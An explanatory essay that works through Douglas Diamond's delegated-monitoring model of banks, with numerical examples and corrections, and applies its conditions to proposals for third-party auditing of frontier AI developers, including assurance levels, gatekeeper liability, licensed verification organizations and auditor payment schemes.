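# Diamond's theory of delegated monitoring and third-party AI auditing

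## How does Diamond's model make a bank trustworthy without anyone watching it?

In delegated monitoring, one agent gathers costly information about a party on behalf of many people who would otherwise each have to gather it. In the textbook case, a bank checks on the firms it lends to so that its thousands of depositors don't have to. People usually describe the weakness of this arrangement by asking who monitors the monitor. Depositors who can't see what a borrower is doing can't see what the banker is doing either, and they have the same problem with anyone they appoint to check on the banker.

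Third-party AI auditors, which are independent of an AI developer and check its systems, practices or claims, put the public in the depositors' position. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders have to rely on auditors because much of the relevant evidence is confidential and takes experts to interpret. The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", which the public would have to trust as well.

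The economist Douglas Diamond worked out an answer for banks in the third chapter of his 1980 Yale dissertation, which later became a journal article, *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1984). The article shows that a bank can reduce the cost of giving a monitor good incentives by lending to many borrowers while owing its own investors a fixed debt.

Economists before Diamond had mostly assumed that banks could do certain things more cheaply than individual savers, without explaining why. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (2022), Diamond recalls asking the more basic question of why there should be a layer between borrowers and investors at all. Fischer Black had argued in 1975 that stock prices now revealed so much information that many of the banks' historic roles were obsolete, and Diamond wanted to know whether any role was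 left. An extra layer doesn't obviously help. *Financial Intermediation and the Economy* (2022), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Diamond shared that year, presents the objection that handing the job to an intermediary "just moves the financing problem up one level".

### When delegation pays

Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, boiled the theory down to an example small enough to check with a pocket calculator. It needs four quantities:

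- K is what it costs one person to monitor one borrower.
- m is the number of investors it takes to fund one borrower.
- S is what monitoring saves, per borrower, compared with lending blind.
- D is the delegation cost per borrower, meaning the cost of giving the monitor a reason to monitor and to pay over what it collects.

Delegated monitoring pays when

K + D ≤ min[S, mK]

The left side is the cost of using a bank, and the right side covers the two alternatives. Investors can lend without monitoring and accept the waste S, or all m of them can monitor for themselves at a total cost of mK. A bank has to cost less than the cheaper alternative.

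If bankers were diligent and honest by nature, D would be zero, and delegation would be worthwhile more or less whenever monitoring was. But investors can't tell whether the banker has done any monitoring, let alone what the results were, so there's no reason yet to expect D to be small.

### Lending without a monitor

The borrower in the example has no money and needs to raise 1 (say, $1 million) for a project. The project will return 1.4 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2, an average of 1.32. There are 10,000 investors with 0.0001 ($100) each. Each wants an expected return of 5%, so together they need to get back 1.05 on average. Everyone is risk neutral, meaning they care only about averages, and everyone knows the odds.

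Only the borrower sees how the project turned out, and the borrower can keep whatever doesn't go to the investors. Economists call it moral hazard when people can gain by acting against the interests of others who can't observe their conduct. Diamond's example is a shop owner who takes some of the sales in cash.

A profit-sharing contract, in which the borrower reports a profit and hands over a fraction of it, fails because the borrower gains by under-reporting. If the true return is V, the report is Z and the investors' share is a, the borrower keeps V − aZ, which is largest when Z is as small as possible. So the borrower reports zero, whatever the project earned. If the contract forbids reports below 1, since everyone knows the project returns at least that much, the borrower reports exactly 1 every time. Even if the investors take all of it, they're short of their 1.05.

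So the investors need a way to punish low payments. In the example, all they can do is liquidate the project, which leaves nothing for anybody. (This is a simplification. Diamond notes that the results are similar if liquidation recovers something, as long as it's much less than the project is worth.) They also have to decide which payments should trigger liquidation. Suppose they would liquidate over a payment of 1.2 but not over a payment of 1. Then no borrower would pay more than 1. A borrower with 1.4 would pay 1 and keep the rest. In general, the borrower pays the lowest amount that avoids liquidation, so it makes sense to pick a single figure f and liquidate only if the borrower pays less than that.

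That is a debt contract, and f is its face value, principal and interest together. With f = 1 the borrower can always pay, but the investors get 1 and need 1.05. With f anywhere between 1 and 1.4, the borrower can pay only when the project returns 1.4, which happens with probability 0.8. The investors therefore need 0.8f = 1.05, which gives f = 1.3125, an interest rate of 31.25%. A successful borrower pays up, because paying leaves 0.0875 and defaulting leaves nothing. (The article prints 0.0825, a slip in the subtraction.)

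This gets the investors their 5% without watching anyone, but it is wasteful. One time in five the project returns 1, the borrower can't pay 1.3125, and the investors destroy something worth 1 even though the borrower has done nothing wrong. They can't be lenient, because a borrower who had 1.4 could claim to have only 1. So unmonitored debt has to promise a fixed payment and penalize the borrower for paying less, whatever the reason. Diamond extends the point to the other covenants in a loan agreement. When lenders can't afford to find out why a borrower broke one, it has to "mean what it says".

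Sometimes the waste is large enough to prevent the loan. In the version in Diamond's Nobel lecture, the project returns 2 or 1 with equal probability. Investors who don't monitor the borrower can get at most 2 half of the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1. They need 1.05, so nobody lends, even though everybody knows that the project returns 1.5 on average.

### What monitoring is worth

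Now suppose that a lender can pay K = 0.0002 ($200) to learn the borrower's business well enough to see the true return. This lender can accept 1 when the borrower has only 1, and insist on the full amount when the borrower has 1.4. The threat of liquidation still makes the borrower pay, but the lender never has to liquidate a borrower who truly cannot pay in full. Without monitoring, liquidation would destroy 1 with probability 0.2, so the expected saving from monitoring is S = 0.2.

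Monitoring costs 0.0002 and saves 0.2, so it is well worthwhile for an investor who can fund the whole project alone. But 10,000 people with $100 each would have to spend $200 apiece to monitor their $100 investments. Their total cost, mK, would be 2, which is more than the project can ever return. Diamond also allows them to commit to monitoring only after a default, which cuts the expected cost to a fifth, but that is still 0.4, twice what monitoring saves.

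So they lend blind at 31.25% and accept the waste, unless they can get one person to do the monitoring for all of them.

### A bank with one loan

That person becomes the banker, and the 10,000 investors become depositors. The banker lends their money to the borrower and monitors the borrower. The banker therefore knows the borrower's return, but the depositors still don't. They now also have to worry about the banker, who knows how much came in and would like to keep some of it.

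Diamond treats the banker exactly as the investors treated the borrower. The banker owes the depositors a fixed amount, and if the payment falls short, they liquidate the bank and again nobody gets anything. One way to read this harsh assumption is that the depositors have to liquidate the borrowers' assets too, in case the banker and the borrowers have been hiding money together.

Delegating the monitoring to a bank achieves nothing if the bank makes only one loan. The depositors need 1.05 on average, so the bank has to promise them more than 1. When the project returns 1, the banker can see that the borrower is telling the truth, so he takes the 1 and doesn't liquidate the project. But the bank owes more than 1, so it defaults and the depositors liquidate it. The bank fails with probability 0.2, in exactly the cases where the borrower would have failed without a bank, and the waste is the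 same size. In the condition, D is therefore at least 0.2, which leaves nothing of S to cover the cost of monitoring.

### A bank with two loans

The banker now lends to a second borrower, identical to the first but with independent returns. The bank takes a total of 2 from 20,000 depositors. Each borrower owes the bank F, and the banker monitors both, collecting F from a borrower who has 1.4 and 1 from a borrower who has 1.

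Suppose for the moment that the bank fails only when both projects do badly, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The depositors then get paid with probability 0.96. For them to average 2.10 (their 2 plus 5%), the bank must promise them a total of 2.10 / 0.96 = 2.1875, an interest rate of 9.375%.

The bank can survive one default if F is high enough. It collects F from the borrower who repays and 1 from the one who defaults, so it needs F + 1 ≥ 2.1875, or F ≥ 1.1875. Nothing prevents the bank from charging this, and borrowers would pay 18.75% instead of the 31.25% they paid before.

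The mechanism is a cross-subsidy in which the good loan covers the shortfall on the bad one, and the depositors never find out. Everyone in the model is risk neutral, so the second loan helps only because the bank has to go through that destructive liquidation less often, not because anyone dislikes risk, which is the usual reason for diversifying. Two loans bring the failure rate down from 20% to 4%, and more independent loans bring it down further.

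### Getting the banker to monitor

All of this assumed that the banker monitors. That takes effort, $200 worth per loan, and nobody would notice if the banker skipped it.

Skipping monitoring hurts the banker only when exactly one of the two borrowers does badly. If both do well, they pay F under the threat of liquidation whether or not the banker has monitored. If both do badly, the bank fails either way. When only one does badly, a banker who has monitored collects 1 from that borrower and the bank survives. Without monitoring, the banker can't tell whether the borrower is lying, has to liquidate the project and gets nothing from it, and the bank fails.

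So the reward for monitoring is whatever the banker has left in that one case, after paying the depositors. This leftover is the banker's residual claim. At F = 1.1875 it is exactly zero, and the banker may as well stay at home. For monitoring to be worthwhile, the residual in the one-default case, times its probability of 0.32, has to cover the cost of monitoring two loans:

0.32 × (1 + F − 2.1875) ≥ 0.0004

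This gives F ≥ 1.18875, so the loan rate has to rise from 18.75% to 18.875%. The banker's position is then as follows.

| Borrowers who do well | Probability | Banker collects | Banker owes | Banker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 2.3775 | 2.1875 | 0.19 |
| One | 0.32 | 2.18875 | 2.1875 | 0.00125 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 2 | 2.1875 | 0 (bank fails) |

The banker's incentive to monitor comes from the 0.00125, not from the total profit. *Banks as Information Producers*, a set of teaching notes that works through the same example, leaves F at 1.1875 and reasons that the banker will monitor because an expected profit of about 0.12 far exceeds the 0.0004 that monitoring costs. But the banker would collect this 0.12 without monitoring, since all of it comes from the case in which both borrowers do well, so it gives the banker no reason to monitor.

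This 0.00125 is expensive to provide. The banker's average take is 0.64 × 0.19 + 0.32 × 0.00125 = 0.122, or 0.061 per loan. Subtracting the monitoring cost of 0.0002 leaves a profit of 0.0608 per loan. Diamond calls this a control rent, the profit above monitoring cost that the monitor must receive so that it chooses to monitor. Competition can't remove it while the bank is limited to two loans. A rival who charged borrowers less than 18.875% would gain nothing from monitoring, and its bank would then fail whenever either loan went bad, which is 36% of the time. Depositors who had accepted 9.375% expecting the bank to fail 4% of the time would get back an average of 1.4 on deposits of 2.

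The rent is a feature of the 1996 version. In the 1984 paper, Diamond allowed non-monetary penalties, such as a ruined reputation, which can hurt a banker who has nothing else to lose. Once he dropped those penalties, the bank had to earn a minimum profit so that the banker had something worth protecting.

### What delegation costs

The delegation cost is the expected loss from the bank's own failures plus the control rent. Diamond puts the first at 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 and the second at 0.0608, so D = 0.1408 per borrower.

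That sum appears to mix units. When the bank fails, two projects worth 1 each are lost, so 0.08 is the expected loss for the two-loan bank, whereas 0.0608 is the rent on a single loan. The expected loss per loan is 0.04, so D = 0.04 + 0.0608 = 0.1008. This corrected figure is calculated here from Diamond's numbers and isn't in his article. The teaching notes repeat the 0.1408.

There are two ways to check this. A borrower pays the bank 0.8 × 1.18875 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.151 on average, and the depositors who fund that loan receive 1.05. The difference of 0.101 can only go to monitoring, the bank's failures and the banker's rent, which together make up K + D. The borrower's gain implies the same total. The borrower keeps 0.8 × 0.0875 = 0.07 on average with unmonitored debt and 1.32 − 1.151 = 0.169 with the bank. The improvement is 0.099, which equals S − 0.101. If D were 0.1408, the improvement would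 be only 0.059.

Either figure is below S = 0.2 and far below mK = 2, so the condition holds and Diamond's conclusion that the bank is worth having still stands. The correction strengthens his case, because delegation with only two loans uses up about half of the saving rather than 70%.

### What the depositors have to see

The depositors do need to know at the outset that the bank will hold two independent loans, on terms that make monitoring worthwhile for the banker. They accepted 9.375% because they believed this, and the 4% failure rate depends on both conditions.

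After that, the depositors need to know very little. They don't learn what either project returned, whether the banker monitored, or whether a borrower who paid only 1 really had only 1. In his Nobel lecture, Diamond imagines the banker, the borrower and the borrower's brother-in-law agreeing to tell the investors that just 1 came in. Under profit-sharing, that lie would make them money. Under a deposit contract it wouldn't reduce what the bank owes, which is 2.1875 regardless of what it says it collected, and a banker who pays less loses the bank. An honest banker with two bad loans loses it as well, which is unfair and is the source of the 0.04 per loan. But this rule means that depositors never have to judge an excuse, because they only need to observe whether they get paid.

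## Why does diversification work, and when does it fail?

A bank with two independent loans still fails 4% of the time, and its banker still collects a large rent. Diamond's 1984 article shows more generally that the delegation cost per borrower falls towards zero as the bank adds independent loans.

Projects in the 1984 model can have many possible returns, and the penalty for paying too little is non-monetary. In his Nobel lecture, Diamond gives debtors' prison as a historical example. The optimal contract is again debt, with a face value h. A borrower who pays a smaller amount z suffers a penalty worth h − z. The borrower's total loss is therefore h either way, and holding money back gains nothing. But a borrower whose project returned only y, with y below h, pays everything and still suffers a penalty worth h − y, which is wasted because nobody receives what the borrower loses.

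The bank signs the same kind of contract with its depositors. Suppose it owes them H per loan and collects an average of G per loan. Its expected penalty per loan is then the average value of max(H − G, 0). With one loan, G varies as much as that borrower's payments, but as the bank adds independent loans, G gets closer to its mean by the law of large numbers. The model assumes that projects return more on average than investors require plus the cost of monitoring, so the bank can set H below G's mean and still satisfy its depositors. With many loans, G then almost never falls below H, so depositors hardly ever have to impose the penalty they threaten.

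The control rent in the 1996 version disappears too. Diamond finds that, in the limit, the bank can lend at 6.275%, which is just enough to pay depositors their 5% and cover the $200 cost of monitoring. He calls this result "too strong" because real defaults are positively correlated and real banks hold a limited number of loans.

The rent disappears because a large bank leaves less to luck. An idle banker collects nothing from borrowers who can't pay in full, so the bank survives only if unusually few borrowers do badly. The table below extends Diamond's example to larger banks, keeping the loan rate at the two-loan bank's 18.875%. (These figures are worked out here and aren't his.)

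| Independent loans | Chance that the bank fails if the banker monitors | Chance that it survives if the banker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.008% | 38% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1.3% |

A banker with only two loans can usually keep the bank without monitoring them, so the bank has to leave the banker a lot of profit to make diligence worthwhile. An idle banker with a hundred loans will almost certainly lose the bank. Because idleness then brings almost no profit, compensating the banker for the work of monitoring is enough.

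### Why risk-neutral people care

Adding loans makes the bank's total collections more variable, but it increases the margin between what the bank collects on average and what it owes much faster. At the same loan rate, going from two loans to a hundred raises the standard deviation of total collections from about $107,000 to $755,000, and the margin from about $115,000 to $10.1 million. Depositors impose the penalty only when losses use up that margin, so even a risk-neutral banker, who doesn't mind variability itself, cares about the margin.

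Hellwig (2000), in *Financial Intermediation with Risk Aversion*, showed that the argument also holds if the banker dislikes risk. This isn't obvious, because a bank that makes more loans adds new risks to those it already has, whereas an investor who splits a fixed sum among more stocks takes a smaller share of each risk.

### When borrowers fail together

All of this depends on the loans being independent. We can use the two-loan example to show how much by letting r be the correlation between the two defaults. At r = 0 the defaults are independent, and at r = 1 the borrowers always default together. This extension is also our own calculation using Diamond's numbers.

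1. Each borrower does badly with probability 0.2, so the variance of a default is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Both borrowers therefore do badly with probability 0.04 + 0.16r.
2. The bank survives with probability 0.96 − 0.16r. To give depositors 2.10 on average, it has to promise them 2.10 / (0.96 − 0.16r).
3. If one borrower does badly, the bank collects F + 1, where F is the face value of each loan. For the bank to survive, F + 1 has to cover the promise to depositors.
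4. Exactly one borrower does badly with probability 0.32(1 − r). Monitoring pays off only in that case, so the banker must then have at least 0.0004 / [0.32(1 − r)] left over, which is 0.00125 / (1 − r).

Together these give the lowest workable face value:

F = 2.10 / (0.96 − 0.16r) − 1 + 0.00125 / (1 − r)

| Correlation r | Chance that both do badly | Lowest workable loan rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 18.9% |
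| 0.1 | 5.6% | 22.6% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.32 | 9.1% | 31.3% |

At a correlation of about 0.32, the bank has to charge 31.25%, the same rate borrowers would pay on unmonitored debt, so borrowers have no reason to use the bank. Monitoring and delegation together now cost 0.2 per loan, which is all that monitoring saves. Bank failures destroy about 0.09 of that 0.2, and nearly all of the remaining 0.11 goes to the banker as rent. The bank still wastes less than half as much as direct lending, but the banker keeps all of the gain.

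A larger bank can withstand more correlation than this, but it can't diversify away a shock that hits every borrower. Suppose that a recession occurs 5% of the time and makes every project return 1, and that the rest of each borrower's 20% risk is independent. The correlation between any two defaults is then about 0.21. A two-loan bank would have to charge about 27%, and a very large bank only about 12.5%. But adding loans removes only the independent part of the risk, so the very large bank would still fail in every recession, and its delegation cost can't fall below 0.05 per loan.

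Diamond makes the same qualification in his Nobel lecture. Banks fail because they are small, depend on one industry, or are "very large but still extremely exposed" to the wider economy. His main example is the housing crisis of 2008–09. Mortgage-backed securities were structured like banks: many loans were pooled, and the senior claims on the pool, which are paid first, were sold to investors. When house prices fell across the United States and elsewhere, mortgage defaults became far more correlated, and the benefit of pooling almost disappeared. The senior securities turned out to be much riskier than expected.

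Some of the correlation among a bank's loans comes from regulation or from the bank's own choices. The United States long prohibited banks from operating across state lines, which in Diamond's view made them much riskier and raised their delegation costs. He also advises banks to hedge any risk that monitoring can't influence, such as a general change in interest rates. Bearing such a risk doesn't improve the banker's incentives, and it can bankrupt a bank even when the banker did everything right. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a bank that can't hedge can hold some equity as a buffer, but too much equity would weaken the threat of bankruptcy that makes the banker monitor.

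### Who keeps the bank diversified?

Once the depositors have handed over their money, the banker earns more by lending to two borrowers who always succeed or fail together than by making the two independent loans the depositors expected. Independent loans earn the banker 0.122 on average. With the linked loans, the bank survives only when both borrowers succeed, but that now happens 80% of the time and leaves the banker 0.19, for an average of 0.152. The banker no longer has any reason to monitor, and the depositors get back an average of 1.75 on their deposits of 2.

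Fixed debt makes a diversified banker monitor, but it also gives the banker an incentive not to diversify. Hellwig (1998), in *Allowing for Risk Choice in Diamond's "Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring"*, studied a version of the model where the bank can fund either a few large projects or many small ones. Debt finance leads the bank to diversify too little unless it can commit to a lending policy in advance. Diversification may also fail when the projects' returns are independent. *Fragility under joint financing*, by Gottardi, Maurin and Monnet, shows that adding a valuable but risky project can then weaken a firm's incentives on its safer ones.

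Diamond accepts in the lecture that banks "do not (or cannot)" commit by contract to stay diversified and hedged, and says that supervisors and regulators therefore have to make sure they do both. He also gives supervisors a role where one bank's failure would damage others, and mentions the stress tests introduced since the crisis, which measure how a bank would cope with a large shock to the whole economy.

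This is a substantial concession. The original argument seemed to end the regress of monitors at the bank, but now depositors depend on another monitor above it, whose own incentives the model doesn't explain. Still, the supervisor has an easier job than the banker. It needs to know how many loans the bank has and what could make them fail together, but not whether a particular shop owner is hiding cash, because Diamond's contract already deals with that problem.

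They also depend on someone to carry out the penalty. According to the Academy's account, Calomiris and Kahn asked in 1991 who would punish the banker when each depositor is small and uninformed. They proposed that deposits people can withdraw on demand solve this problem, because suspicious depositors can start a run. But this gives depositors a reason to monitor the bank, which delegation was supposed to spare them.

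### Depositors who check the bank

Krasa and Villamil objected in *Monitoring the Monitor* (1990 working paper, 1992 journal article) that Diamond's non-monetary penalties had no upper limit and were hard to justify on economic grounds. In their model, depositors who receive less than the bank owes them can pay to verify what it collected. The findings stay private, so each depositor who wants to know has to pay separately. If one depositor could publish the findings, nobody else would need to monitor the bank.

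A larger bank is more work to check. Krasa and Villamil assume that the cost to each depositor rises in proportion to the number of borrowers, so the probability of failure has to approach zero faster than the cost of checking grows. They prove that it does, using the large deviation principle, a result in probability theory. It implies that the chance of a bad average falls exponentially as the number of independent loans rises.

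In Diamond's example, each depositor in a failed bank has to spend $200 per loan to check the books. With two loans and a 4% chance of failure, the expected cost is $16 for every $100 deposited, more than the borrowers could cover. With ten loans, it is about 16 cents. So depositors can be willing to monitor a diversified bank because they will almost never have to.

But the exponential fall requires the loans to be independent, and when they aren't, this solution does worse than Diamond's. In the example with the 5% recession, each depositor in a bank with a hundred loans would face an expected checking cost of $1,000 on a $100 deposit, and the cost would be higher at a larger bank. Depositors couldn't check all the books, though they could do better by checking only part of them.

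### Selling information instead of lending

In a 1984 passage that Krasa and Villamil quote, Diamond observed that financial intermediaries typically don't announce what they learn about borrowers or "serve an auditor's function". An auditor's product is its announcement, and customers may have no quick way to tell whether it was prepared carefully.

In *Information Reliability and a Theory of Financial Intermediation*, published in the same journal issue as Diamond's article, Ramakrishnan and Thakor (1984) ask when people who produce information for others would gain by forming a coalition. They conclude that a coalition can improve welfare when some people know more than others and the information meant to close that gap may be unreliable. This gives a firm of information producers a reason to exist even if it never lends money.

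Millon and Thakor, in *Moral Hazard and Information Sharing*, describe something even closer to an audit firm. Screening agents certify what companies are worth, and their pay depends on later checks of their work. The checks are noisy, so a careful agent can look careless through bad luck. Agents who join together can pool this risk, which makes each agent's pay less variable. They value this because they are risk averse, a benefit that pooling lacks in Diamond's model. Millon and Thakor find that this benefit alone doesn't explain why such firms form, and that the agents must also gain from sharing information with one another.

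Neither coalition has depositors who will notice if a fixed payment is missed. For Millon and Thakor's agents, the later check takes the place of that payment, so their incentives can only be as good as the check. It has to be carried out by someone who can recognize bad work.

### What the result needs

Diamond's bank can do without depositors who watch its lending only if the following conditions hold together.

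1. **A fixed obligation.** The monitor owes an amount that doesn't depend on what it reports.
2. **Observable default.** The people relying on the monitor can tell whether it has met the obligation without having to judge the quality of its work.
3. **A costly penalty.** Default costs the monitor more than it could gain by cheating, and someone is willing and able to impose the penalty even when the monitor has merely been unlucky.
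4. **A residual claim that depends on monitoring.** Monitoring has to raise what the monitor expects to have left, after meeting its obligation, by more than the work costs.
5. **Many weakly correlated clients.** The monitor has enough of them that bad luck rarely causes a default and good luck rarely hides idleness. It also has to stay diversified after people have started to rely on it, which may take a supervisor.

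## How does the theory enter work on third-party AI auditors?

The literature on AI auditing starts from the problem that Diamond's theory addresses, but instead of using his solution, it mostly relies on auditors' reputations and on licences and payments that a government can take away.

### What AI auditors do

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties verifying what the leading AI developers claim about safety and security, and evaluating the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" here means at most a year behind the state of the art. The auditors would look at the whole company, not just individual models, because a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally. They would need access to things like model internals, training processes, governance records and staff.

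Delegating the checks to an auditor makes sense partly because the evidence is confidential and hard to interpret. It also avoids duplicated work. If m users, investors and insurers each ran their own check, the total cost would be mK in Diamond's notation, instead of K for a single check whose published verdict can serve any number of readers. Separate checks are probably even less practical here than in banking, because each extra inspector could leak the developer's secrets.

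The saving is easy to see, but the delegation cost D is the difficulty. Someone who reads an auditor's verdict learns little about the audit work behind it. Under the proposal, outsiders might see only a summary or a redacted report, while the full report goes to the company's board and executives and sometimes to a regulator.

To make verdicts easier to interpret, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An AAL-1 audit matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-level risks. The paper recommends that all frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the leading developers move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible when the paper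 came out in January 2026. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company.

The levels describe how much an audit depends on the developer's honesty. They don't remove the need to trust the auditor, who could still do careless work and label it AAL-2.

The usual remedy is to have someone check the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes how auditors customarily audit one another, and how public bodies oversee them in some industries. One such body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American public companies and is the model for Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors". Diamond meant his contract to make this oversight unnecessary, but he ended up needing a supervisor to keep banks diversified.

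The same 2024 paper uses "third-party" more strictly than most of this literature. It calls outside auditors "external" if the developer hires them, and reserves "third-party" for those the developer doesn't hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Most of the proposals below would let the developer pay the auditor.

### Who cites Diamond?

No work on AI auditing has been confirmed to cite Diamond's 1984 article. Bova et al. (2024) come about as close to his subject as this literature gets in *Both eyes open*, which builds a formal model of how to pay AI auditors, but they don't cite him. Hadfield and Clark (2026) don't cite him where they introduce their scheme for licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets*, and Langenbucher (2026) doesn't cite him where she lays out the theory of financial gatekeepers in *AI Gatekeepers*.

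That is a small sample of a large literature on auditing, certification and insurance, and somebody may well have made the connection elsewhere. But these writers had obvious occasion to use Diamond and drew on other work instead. Langenbucher uses legal scholarship about auditors and credit rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark build on work about regulation that sets outcomes instead of detailed rules. The reference list of *Outsider Oversight* (2022), an earlier proposal for AI audits, includes research on rating agencies and on requiring companies to change audit firms regularly. The saving from delegation appears in this work without reference to Diamond. Bova et al.'s model does not use his diversification result, and gatekeeper theory gives a different reason for auditors to have many clients.

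### Reputation

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early argument for third-party AI auditing, relied partly on auditors' reputations. It cited financial accounting, where firms prefer to hire credible auditors. It also called for government and civil society to hold the auditors accountable.

Langenbucher sets out the theory of gatekeepers, private parties that can disrupt a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by refusing to certify the accounts. Gatekeepers usually gain less from the misconduct than the client does, and they have more to lose, because they have built up a reputation over many engagements.

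A simplified version shows what this depends on. (The notation isn't Langenbucher's.) Suppose an auditor has n clients and earns a profit of v from each. It could gain b by going easy on one of them. If this came out, which happens with probability q, it would lose all its clients. The auditor stays honest if

q × n × v > b

Having many clients helps make an auditor trustworthy, as it does for Diamond's bank, but for almost the opposite reason. The bank needs many borrowers so that good and bad luck cancel out, which works only if they don't all fail together. Reputation deters the auditor from misconduct because one scandal can drive away all its clients at once.

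The weak point is q. Langenbucher reports critics' objection that markets often can't tell, even afterwards, that a gatekeeper has failed, whereas Diamond's depositors notice when the bank doesn't pay them. A gatekeeper may even profit from being known as accommodating, and one client's fees can outweigh the rest of its business.

Some scholars therefore want to add strict liability, which would make gatekeepers pay for harm even if they had been careful. They cite the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis, and would soften the rule with liability caps and other measures. Strict liability is the closest legal counterpart to Diamond's debt contract, since both impose a penalty regardless of the reason for the failure.

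Langenbucher rejects it for AI gatekeepers. Her discussion of liability moves "from a rule-bound world to a state in flux". That would matter because, if nobody has settled what a good AI audit consists of, a careful auditor can easily turn out to have been wrong. In Diamond's terms, undeserved penalties become more common, and the delegation cost D rises.

She recommends three other measures:

- Gatekeepers would disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and issue compact certificates or scores for individual clients.
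- They would have to meet accreditation and independence requirements, modelled on the EU's rules for "notified bodies", the accredited organizations that assess products against EU law.
- The client would have something like an audit committee to deal with the gatekeeper, designed to help lawyers and engineers understand each other.

These are mostly controls on how the auditor works. Someone has to be able to judge whether the methods are sound and the auditor is really independent. Diamond's depositors never have to make that kind of judgement about their banker.

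### Licensed auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, propose that the government judge auditors by results. They first circulated the proposal in 2019. They object to existing approaches because governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and industry standards leave political choices to unelected people.

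In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find better and cheaper methods. For example, the government could limit how often a bank's systems approve fraudulent transactions, and a private regulator might then write software that automatically samples the bank's transactions. The government would audit the private regulators against the outcomes it had set.

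This resembles Diamond's arrangement in that the penalty depends on a result. It should work best for something like fraud, which happens often enough to be counted. If the outcome is "no catastrophe", a bad regulator and a good one may have identical records for years. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also objects to letting the companies choose, and would rely on liability insurers instead.

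American legislators have taken up the idea as independent verification organizations (IVOs). As originally proposed, an IVO is a government-licensed private body that certifies developers against public safety outcomes, but the laws passed so far are more modest.

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Designation recognizes expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

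The agency must consider several grounds for suspending or terminating a designation, including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Harm from a system the IVO approved isn't on the list, though it could presumably count as evidence of incompetence.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the law would have had courts presume that a certified developer sued over an injury or property damage had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

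Virginia and Connecticut have gone less far. According to Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes IVOs, Virginia has ordered a study of an IVO framework, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot program.

The federal proposal is much stronger. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO. These are companies that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department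 at least every six months.

The bill also contains something like Diamond's penalty. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The IVO would keep its licence, though, if it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy.

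The exception seems fair, because without it an IVO could lose its licence when a client ignored good advice. But it requires someone to judge the monitor's work, which Diamond's contract had made unnecessary. Diamond's depositors only have to notice a missed payment, whereas an official applying the exception has to decide whether the IVO's remedy would have worked and whether the IVO's assessment was deficient. Even the trigger requires judgement, because the bill defines "acceptable" by weighing a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk.

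### Paying auditors to be careful

Bova et al. look at a milder penalty, in which the government takes back a payment. In their model, the government requires every AI firm to use an auditor but can't tell good auditors from poor ones. The auditors first decide whether to invest in good methods. A good auditor catches an unsafe firm with probability 0.6 and earns 1 less profit than a poor auditor, which never catches unsafe firms. The firms see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to be safe.

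Firms are tempted to be unsafe because they are racing for a prize. In the main example, a firm that skips safety moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches the unsafe firm, it must slow to half the speed of a safe firm.

By the paper's payoff formulas, two safe firms under a poor auditor would get 49 each, and two unsafe firms would get 30 each. But a safe firm racing an unsafe one would get −1, so both firms end up unsafe even though both would be better off if both were safe. Under a good auditor, a safe firm racing an unsafe one would get 39, compared with 25 if it were unsafe too. Being safe also gives a firm a higher payoff than being unsafe when its rival is safe, so both firms choose to be safe.

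The next table shows what an auditor earns under different ways of spending 1.2 per firm, once the firms have responded.

| Auditor | Firms' behaviour | Flat fee | Bounty for catching an unsafe firm | Payment withdrawn after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Safe | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Poor | Unsafe | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

A flat fee gives auditors no incentive to audit well. A bounty for catching misconduct also fails, even though only an auditor with good methods can collect it. Firms behave well under a good auditor, so the auditor catches nothing and earns no bounty to cover the cost of its methods, however large the bounty is.

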